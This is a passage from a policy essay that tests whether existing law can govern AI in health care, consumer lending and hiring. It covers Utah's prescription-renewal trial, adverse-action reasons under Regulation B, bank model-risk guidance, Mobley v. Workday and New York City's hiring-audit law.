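Politico reported in January 2026 that the program covers about 190 common drugs, but not pain medicines, ADHD drugs or injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the program can work alone. Doctronic's malpractice insurance covers the program. The company had also given the state a comparison of its AI with doctors on 500 urgent care cases, in which their treatment plans matched 99.2 percent of the time.

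A match of 99.2 percent leaves four cases in which the program and the doctors disagreed, and we can't tell from the percentage who was right. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the 250 reviews of renewals are better evidence. But even if doctors find no serious errors in them, that rules out only error rates above about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 serious errors. Utah therefore needs doctors to keep reviewing a sample after the program starts working alone, and it should publish how often they would have refused or changed a renewal.

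The same-treatment test favors a trial here. Many American clinics already let nurses renew routine prescriptions by following a protocol, and patients who run out of blood pressure pills because they can't get an appointment are at risk too. But in those clinics a doctor sets the protocol and is responsible for the results. Utah's waiver is easier to defend if a named person at Doctronic has the same role.

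The American Medical Association (AMA) has taken a harder line. Members proposed a resolution calling for model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing, and against independent licenses for AI "providers" (American Medical Association, 2026). Delegates at its annual meeting adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and not decide autonomously (American Medical Association, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). A permanent ban would apply even to a program that had proved safer than doctors, and it would protect the work of the people proposing it. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, made a better argument in an op-ed on the Utah trial: physicians must trust that somebody has rigorously evaluated these systems before they reach patients, a demand that companies can meet with evidence (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With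 AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

Chatbots that pose as professionals are a simpler problem, because a person who falsely claims to be a licensed therapist breaks the law in every state. Since January 2026, California has let its licensing boards act against developers whose AI implies that a licensed human is providing the care. Illinois went further and banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000. That month, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI for allegedly marketing chatbots as mental health tools. The AMA has asked Congress for a national ban on portraying chatbots as licensed clinicians, enforced by the FTC, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). It also wants FDA review when a chatbot's answers work as clinical care.

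### Verdicts

| Exception | Difference that matters | Who must prove what | Is liability enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change control plans | Makers can foresee and test many updates | Maker, once, for the whole plan | No, a slow decline is hard to trace | Keep, but compare every version with the original |
| Decision-support exclusion | A professional can check the advice, though often badly | Nobody, before sale | Not if the doctor acted reasonably | Keep for low-risk advice, and require tests with planted errors for the rest |
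| Non-enforcement for single recommendations | Sometimes only one option is right | Maker judges its own case | Same gap as above | Keep, but require makers to publish the product and their reasons |
| More uncertainty before sale, with monitoring | Makers can watch software and withdraw it quickly | Maker, partly after sale | No, rare errors take too long to show | Allow for mild harms or small first releases |
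| Utah's prescription renewals | Narrow task that clinics already delegate | Company, while patients use it | Partly, since there is insurance | Allow as a trial, with continued sampling and an end date |
| Ban on chatbots posing as clinicians | None needed, since people may not do it either | The enforcer | No, patients may rely on the claim before any injury | Adopt, since it extends the baseline rule |

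The decision-support exclusion needs the most repair, though AI is not the main reason. Congress wrote it in 2016 for software whose reasoning a doctor could follow, but it now covers some products whose reasoning a doctor can read but not follow. A public list of products that rely on the exclusion, or on the FDA choosing not to enforce its rules, would cost makers very little and would help researchers find out which products are wrong too often.

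## Finance: reasons for refusal and control of models

Finance offers the best evidence that existing rules can handle AI. Lenders scored applicants with statistical formulas for decades before they used machine learning, so American credit law already covers decisions made by formula. Bank supervisors have also expected banks to check their models since 2011, and neither set of rules was written for a particular technique.

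### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress amended it in 1976 so that refused applicants could learn why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it cannot give as a reason that the applicant fell short of its passing score.

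The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes official comments on it. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must come from what that officer actually reviewed, so the duty is the same whether a person, a formula or a neural network makes the decision.

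Suppose the average applicant scores 650 on a lender's scorecard, the pass mark is 600, and one applicant scores 580. Compared with the average, this applicant lost 40 points for heavy use of credit cards, 25 for a short credit history and 5 for recent inquiries (applications to other lenders). The refusal notice should name card use and length of credit history. The inquiries hardly mattered, because without them the applicant would still have failed, with 585 points.

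Even a scorecard can rank the reasons for a refusal in two ways, because the CFPB accepts a comparison either with all applicants, as above, or with those who barely passed. People who barely pass also tend to use their cards heavily, so compared with them the same applicant might lose only 8 points for card use, 15 for short history and 2 for inquiries, which would make short history the main reason.

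### When the factors interact

A scorecard assigns points to each factor separately. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor often depends on another. Suppose that heavy card use always lowers the score by 35 points and a short history always lowers it by 10. Recent inquiries have no effect if the applicant has a long history, but take off 30 points if the history is short. An applicant with all three problems loses 75 points and scores 575.

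The lender could change one factor at a time to a typical value and see how far the score rises. Changing the short history to a typical length raises the score by 40 points, 10 for the history itself and 30 for the inquiries, which no longer lower the score. Alternatively, the lender could use Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. This splits the 30 points equally between history and inquiries.

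| Factor | Points recovered by fixing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 40 | 25 |
| Heavy card use | 35 | 35 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 105 | 75 |

The two columns rank the factors differently, with short history first in one and card use first in the other, though both calculations are correct. Fixing factors one at a time shows what would have changed the decision, but it counts the 30 shared points twice. Shapley values divide the 75 points the applicant actually lost among the factors.

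In this case the lender could list all three factors. But if a model has 300 inputs and the notice has room for four reasons, switching methods could remove from the notice a factor that the first method ranked near the top.

Part of the difficulty in giving reasons for refusal comes from the CFPB's comments. Both methods they describe compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, but a model with interactions has no such points until someone chooses how to assign them. The comments also accept any method with "substantially similar" results, but this standard is hard to apply when there are no results to compare with. A new comment with a worked example would fix this.

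Most of the problem, however, comes from the lender's method. The lender could have chosen a model with few interactions between variables. It can also pick an attribution method before it sees any applications, use the same method for everyone, and test the notices by rerunning the model. If a notice gives high card use as a reason for refusal, the score should rise when the lender enters a lower figure.

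### The withdrawn circulars

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand their own model was no defense. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders may rely on the checklist in its sample forms only if the reasons they tick are specific and are the main reasons for the refusal.

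The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The duty that the circulars interpreted remains, because Congress created it and Regulation B still contains it. The Act has no exemption for a lender that calls its model too opaque to explain.

The more serious weakness is enforcement. Refused applicants can sue, but someone who received a false reason may never find out that it was false. The Act also limits punitive damages in a class action to $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For a bank with a net worth of $10 billion, the limit is 0.005 percent of its net worth. Without an active federal bureau, enforcement depends largely on the states.

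### Earnest

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state used its general consumer protection law, and Earnest denied breaking any law.

The system that the state criticized most was simple, although the press release emphasized AI. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate at the applicant's school. The state alleged that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested for such effects.

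Earnest employees who refused an application chose reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times lacked factors that the lending model had used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. The company later used a model to generate the reasons, but this model sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to inspect it.

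People also caused much of the trouble. Until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could override the model, and they had no written policy for doing so. Applicants with jobs at top law firms might get better terms than their score alone would have earned. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly to reproduce its earlier decisions, which would have built the underwriters' habits into the software.

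Under the settlement, Earnest must test its lending models for discrimination every year, keep records of each decision for four years, and be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice. It must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models. Federal law requires true reasons but leaves the choice of model to the lender. Requiring interpretable models is reasonable for a company accused of sending false reasons, but it would be too broad as a rule for every lender, because some may be able to explain a complex model accurately.

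### Discrimination without intent

The Massachusetts case also relied on a federal rule that has since changed. From 1977, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because of its disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the test because it read the Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21.

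The legal dispute is over what Congress meant in 1974. KPMG (2026) explains that the CFPB reads "on the basis of" as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its actions. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted the effects test for about 50 years.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, are fair-lending consultancies, so they also have a commercial interest in the old rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs never asked the judge to suspend the new rule during the case, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second lawsuit on October 29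 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The requirement to prove intent applies equally to decisions made by people, so it is not an exception for AI. But it matters most for models, because they have no intentions. Suppose a program learns that graduates of certain colleges default more often, and so charges Black applicants more. A claimant would have to show that someone at the lender wanted that result or deliberately chose the college variable as a substitute for race.

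Other laws still cover some of these cases. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, which protects people who apply for mortgages but not for car loans or credit cards. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own. The Massachusetts case would be harder to bring today, because the state alleged that Earnest's use of school default rates broke state law partly by breaking the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The state also alleged that the practice was unfair in itself, and it could still make that argument.

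The claim that existing law covers biased lending software was much stronger in 2024 than it is now. Whether it holds today depends on the loan, the state and the kind of discrimination.

### How banks check their models

Models can also lose banks money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate each one, and monitor its performance afterward. The guidance covered any quantitative method that turned data into estimates.

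Monitoring works well here because loans produce clear results. If a model predicts that 3 percent of 2,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 60 defaults. Chance alone would rarely push the number above about 75, so 100 defaults would show a problem with the model or the economy.

But the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects good borrowers can pass every check. The guidance protects the bank's money, and applicants have to rely on the right to reasons and on discrimination law.

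The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the White House's science office that applying the 2011 guidance more broadly could build public trust in AI across financial services. Six months later, on April 17, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps inventories, validation and monitoring as good practice and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

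The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers ordinary machine learning. Banks are to use their existing risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need. An opinion piece in American Banker (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to sort out the risks themselves.

Novelty is a weak reason for the exclusion, because the guidance treats complexity and untested assumptions as sources of risk, and new models tend to have more of both. A better reason would be that banks validate a model by comparing its estimates with what happened, which makes little sense for a chatbot that summarizes meetings. But if a bank uses a language model to estimate the chance that a company will default, it can compare the estimates with actual defaults, as with any other model. The exclusion should therefore depend on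 what the tool does. Otherwise, a bank could take its credit model out of the guidance's scope by replacing an old formula with a language model, which its supervisors understand less well.

The exclusion may be temporary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". The request was still only planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

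### Trading apps that learn what makes people trade

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a technology-specific rule requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in the software they use to deal with investors. For example, a trading app might learn which notifications make its customers trade most often, which earns the broker money but usually costs the customers money. The proposal covered any analytical or computational method that predicts or directs investment behavior, a definition broad enough to include some spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with more than a dozen others from the previous administration.

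The worry about apps that encourage customers to trade more was sound, but it did not require a rule about technology. Since 2020, brokers have had to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and to end sales contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited time. An app tuned to increase trading resembles such a contest, but without a time limit. A notification from the app may not count as a recommendation, but the SEC could have widened the definition to include it, whether a person or software sent it.

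### Britain and the European Union

Britain has gone furthest in relying on existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan to introduce extra rules for AI. It pointed instead to two general sets of rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and a separate regime makes named senior managers answerable for their part of the business, whether a mistake comes from a model or a junior employee.

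In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Its recommendations were milder. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities. It also called for stress tests based on AI failures, and for the Treasury to use an existing power to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision.

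None of this calls for a special legal regime. In the terms of Step 1, the committee mostly complained about unclear rules and unused powers, and the FCA's refusal to write AI rules doesn't answer that complaint. The managers' regime in particular needs explaining, because a manager can hardly know which steps are reasonable with a model bought from another company if the regulator hasn't said.

The EU's AI Act classes software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. This classification brings extra duties, which will apply from December 2027. Banks can meet some of them through the internal controls that financial law already requires.

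European law already gave applicants substantial rights. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data led to the result, and that a complex formula did not meet this requirement. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The first column of the table above shows this calculation.

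The AI Act therefore adds little to an individual's right to reasons. It does add a check that doesn't depend on anyone complaining, which is useful because a refused applicant can't see how others were treated. But the Act doesn't cover rules written entirely by people, so a scorecard like Earnest's could fall outside the high-risk duties in Europe, although it allegedly did the harm those duties are meant to prevent.

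### Many firms, one model

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, warned that a future financial crisis might begin with many firms relying on the same model or data. If the model or data were wrong about a risk, the firms would all make the same trades at once. Regulators who checked each firm separately could miss the problem, as with shared hiring software.

The best evidence that it is dangerous for many investors to use similar strategies comes from before modern AI. In the 1980s large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy that automatically sold stock futures as prices fell. This added to the selling on October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. In August 2007 many funds that picked stocks with statistical models lost heavily within a few days, while the market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied the episode and thought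 the most likely cause was that one or more funds sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares that the others also held.

There is less evidence about AI itself. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75 percent of firms used AI, and a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. The three most common model suppliers made up 44 percent of those named. This shows that firms share suppliers, but not that they make the same trades. If two banks used the same language model to answer customers and write code, its failure would cause an outage at both without moving any prices.

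One experiment points the other way. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve (2025) had language models play a trading game that economists had earlier used on finance professionals. Each player gets different private information about an asset and can see what others have done. The models followed the crowd less often than people did and relied more on their private information. That is mildly reassuring about panics, but in a real market, thousands of copies of one model would read the same news at the same moment and could reach the same conclusion without copying each other.

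Regulators should therefore treat the risk as plausible but unproven, and use tools that don't require proof of it. After 1987 American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading during a steep fall whatever the cause. Since 2025 European supervisors have directly overseen technology suppliers that they consider critical to finance, many of which sell cloud services. For AI, the cheapest useful step is to make firms report which outside models they use for trading and lending. Supervisors could then feed the same bad news to several firms' systems and see whether they all sell. Limiting how many firms may use one model would require better evidence than anyone has, and it could push some firms toward worse models.

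### Verdicts

| Exception | Difference that matters | Who must prove what | Is liability enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A special rule on reasons for AI refusals | Interacting factors have no points of their own | Lender, for every refusal | No, applicants rarely detect a false reason | Reject, but update the comments to Regulation B and enforce the duty |
| Leaving generative AI out of bank model guidance | Some outputs can't be compared with results | Bank judges its own tools | Only for the bank's own losses | Narrow it to tools that make no estimates or decisions |
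| The SEC's duty for predictive software | Apps can learn what makes each customer trade | Firm, for each conflict | Partly, but small losses rarely justify a lawsuit | Reject as drafted, and widen the meaning of "recommendation" |
| The EU's high-risk class for credit scoring | Applicants can't see how a score treats others | Provider, before use | No, a refusal is hard to prove wrong | Keep the testing, and extend it to scorecards written by hand |
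| Limits on firms sharing a model | Copies of one model may act together | Regulator | No, no single firm causes the harm | Not yet, but require reporting and joint stress tests |

The rules on reasons for refusal need repair most urgently in American lending. The CFPB could add a method for handling interacting factors to its comments, and require lenders to rerun the model to confirm that each stated reason lowered the score. This check would be inexpensive because software can repeat a decision exactly. The change in disparate impact is harder to repair, because if the Supreme Court adopts the CFPB's reading, only Congress or the states could restore the old protection.

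## Employment: the same discrimination law, plus audits and notices

The CFPB could remove the disparate-impact test from lending by rewriting its own regulation, but no agency can remove it from hiring, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The test comes from a 1971 Supreme Court ruling against Duke Power, a North Carolina company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements had much to do with the work.

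A disparate-impact case has up to three stages:

1. The applicant identifies a hiring practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity between groups.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would have served it as well with less disparity.

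These stages are the same whether a person or a program does the screening. Under Title VII, if an applicant shows that the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, so the applicant can challenge an opaque model without anyone having to explain what happens inside it.

The law protects older workers less. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

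### The four-fifths comparison

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first stage. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of a disparity if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a program advances 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.67, which is below 0.8. The women's rate would have to be at least 24 percent to meet the four-fifths threshold.

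The rule is crude because it ignores the number of applicants. A gap of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in ten if 100 men and 100 women applied, but almost never if 1,000 of each did. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance.

Pooling data from several employers can hide the gap completely. In this invented example, two employers use the same screening program, and women mostly apply to the one that accepts more people.

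| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Employer B | 120 of 200 (60%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 1.00 |

Each employer fails the four-fifths comparison, but the pooled figures show women and men advancing at the same rate. The remedy is to compare within each employer first and then add up the results. Employer A advanced 280 of its 1,000 applicants, a fifth of whom were women, so equal treatment would have advanced 56 women instead of 40. At Employer B, it would have advanced 352 instead of 320. Together, the two employers advanced 48 too few women. Combining employers this way helps applicants, because a gap too small to prove at one employer may be clear across fifty.

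### What AI changes

AI makes the first stage harder for applicants. They may not know that a program screened them, so they don't know which practice to challenge. A vendor they have never dealt with may hold the records that would show a disparity. And if one program serves many employers, each employer may have too little data to reveal a problem.

The third stage could become easier. To show that a human recruiter had a fairer alternative, a claimant has to speculate about what the recruiter would have done. With software, an expert can remove one input, rerun the old applications and count how many people from each group advance. But this requires access to the model and the applications, so the claimant again depends on the vendor.

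### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in February 2023. His case is testing whether existing discrimination law applies to vendors. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

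Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that employment law didn't cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguished an automated agent from "a live human one".

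Lin had asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. They acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employer would fail unless the employer knew. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be. Lin distinguished this from an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones. The company that makes the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Colorado's legislature drew a similar line by listing excluded products.

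I think this reading of the statute is right and a good example of the same-treatment test, since an outside recruiter doing the same work would be covered. But this reading is one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

The case has grown a great deal since then:

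- In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age claim. Lin treated Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", even though employers gave its results different weight.
- In March 2026, as HR Dive reports, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age-discrimination law protects only employees and not applicants. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under that law, so the result could differ in other states.
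- In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that a vendor is directly liable under that act for its own part in hiring. Because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California, applicants in other states can use the act too.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

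In its filings, Workday challenges the plaintiffs' evidence. It argues that the three disputed features came from two different developers and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. It also argues that there is no evidence the features scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. In their own statements, the plaintiffs describe being rejected by or hearing nothing from both the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

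The last point is a fair criticism, because rejection alone is weak evidence of discrimination. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million offers, or about 13 applications for every offer. A better test would compare outcomes for older and younger applicants at employers that used a feature and at employers that didn't. If the gap were wider at the employers that used it, the software would be a likely cause.

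The test requires applicants' ages, which many employers don't ask for, to avoid accusations of discrimination. An expert might estimate them from graduation dates, such as the 1995 date on Mobley's résumé. But if the data don't allow even an estimate, 15,000 people could have a valid legal theory and no way to prove it. They would have the same problem if a human recruiter had screened them without recording their ages, though no recruiter screens people for hundreds of employers at once.

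### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to produce the missing evidence before anyone sues. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or choose whom to promote must

- hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities
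- post a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative

The city's rules do not oblige the employer to grant that request.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. It does not apply to an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is covered, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes their discretion as "unfettered".

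*Null Compliance* (2024), for which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, found that only 18 had posted audit reports (4.6 percent) and 13 had posted notices (3.3 percent). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of unique reports in that study at 13, so some of the 18 employers had apparently posted the same one. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report is violating the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

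Among the unique reports, 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8. Published results may look better than results overall, because an employer that gets a bad result can drop the tool or decide that the law never covered it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could also publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, but that would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under Title VII. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most reason not to publish.

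Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Some employers had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, and the city kept no public collection of the reports.

The audits were also missing data. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, and 20 of them advanced. If all 100 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73. This is the extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often turn a pass into a failure. They also criticize opaque pooling of several employers' data. The city's rules let an employer rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, so an employer in Employer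 A's position could post a perfect score.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability, so they would have given Mobley no information about two of his three original claims.

Enforcement was also poor. The State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. A technology company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement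 Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two genuine complaints in two years.

Waiting for complaints makes little sense, because people complain about a missing notice only if they already know about the tool. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it would not fix what they measure or which employers the definition leaves out.

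### Illinois and California extend the old law

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to make it a civil rights violation, from January 1, 2026, for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes, and they may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. People can complain to the state's human rights department and then go to court.

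As drafted, the zip-code ban fails the same-treatment test, because a manager who discards résumés from certain neighborhoods does the same harm without software. The amendment also doesn't spell out the business-necessity defense. If courts decide the defense is unavailable, a program that tests a real job skill could be illegal even though a paper test with identical results would be lawful. That would be a much larger exception than Illinois seems to have intended.

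California's Civil Rights Council took a more careful route. Its regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions and keep the usual defenses. They count a company as an employer's agent if it does work such as screening applicants on the employer's behalf, so California applicants don't depend on a judge agreeing with Lin. Employers must keep automated-decision data for at least four years. A court may also consider whether anybody tested the tool for bias, how well they tested it, and what the employer did about the results. The state's privacy rules on automated decisions are separate and start in 2027.

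| | New York City | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Using a tool that dominates the decision | Using AI in an employment decision | Using software that makes or helps make the decision |
| Is an unequal result illegal? | Not under this law | Yes | Yes, unless the employer has a defense |
| Must the employer test? | Yes, every year | No | No, but the lack of a test can count against it |
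| Can applicants sue for discrimination under it? | No, they need another law | Yes | Yes |

New York requires employers to test their software for bias but attaches no consequences to the results. California makes employers liable for discrimination and lets them decide how to avoid it. California's design is better, mainly because it applies whether or not the employer calls the software decisive. It also gives employers a reason to fix bad results. Its weakness is that enforcement still depends on someone suspecting discrimination and suing. New York's notices could help with that if employers posted them, so the two designs would work better together.

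Herbosch argues for this general approach of adding narrow procedural duties, such as documentation, to established legal regimes. Connecticut has made a smaller addition. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), employers there have been barred since October 1, 2026 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. If Lin is right about existing law, this changes little, but claimants no longer have to argue that AI is no defense.

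### The federal government steps back

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact enforcement by federal agencies (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Under the previous administration the agency had filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

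The statute has not changed, so applicants can still sue and employers still have to justify practices with unequal effects. But EEOC commissioners can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, and the agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. A private claimant has to get past a motion to dismiss before demanding records, which took Mobley more than a year and a second complaint.

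The EEOC's retreat weakens the claim that existing law is enough, though for a reason unrelated to the technology. The law still covers biased hiring software, but the public enforcer best able to find out whether a program is biased has pulled back. This matters most where applicants can't see how they were screened. People who opposed AI-specific rules in 2023 could point to the EEOC for enforcement, and now they have to point to private lawyers and the states.

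### Are people or programs more biased?

Much of the argument over special duties rests on assumptions about whether software discriminates more than people do. The best evidence on people comes from experiments in which researchers send employers invented résumés that differ only in the name. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with typically white names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time in Boston and Chicago, and the same résumés with typically Black names 6.45 percent of the time, a ratio of 0.67.

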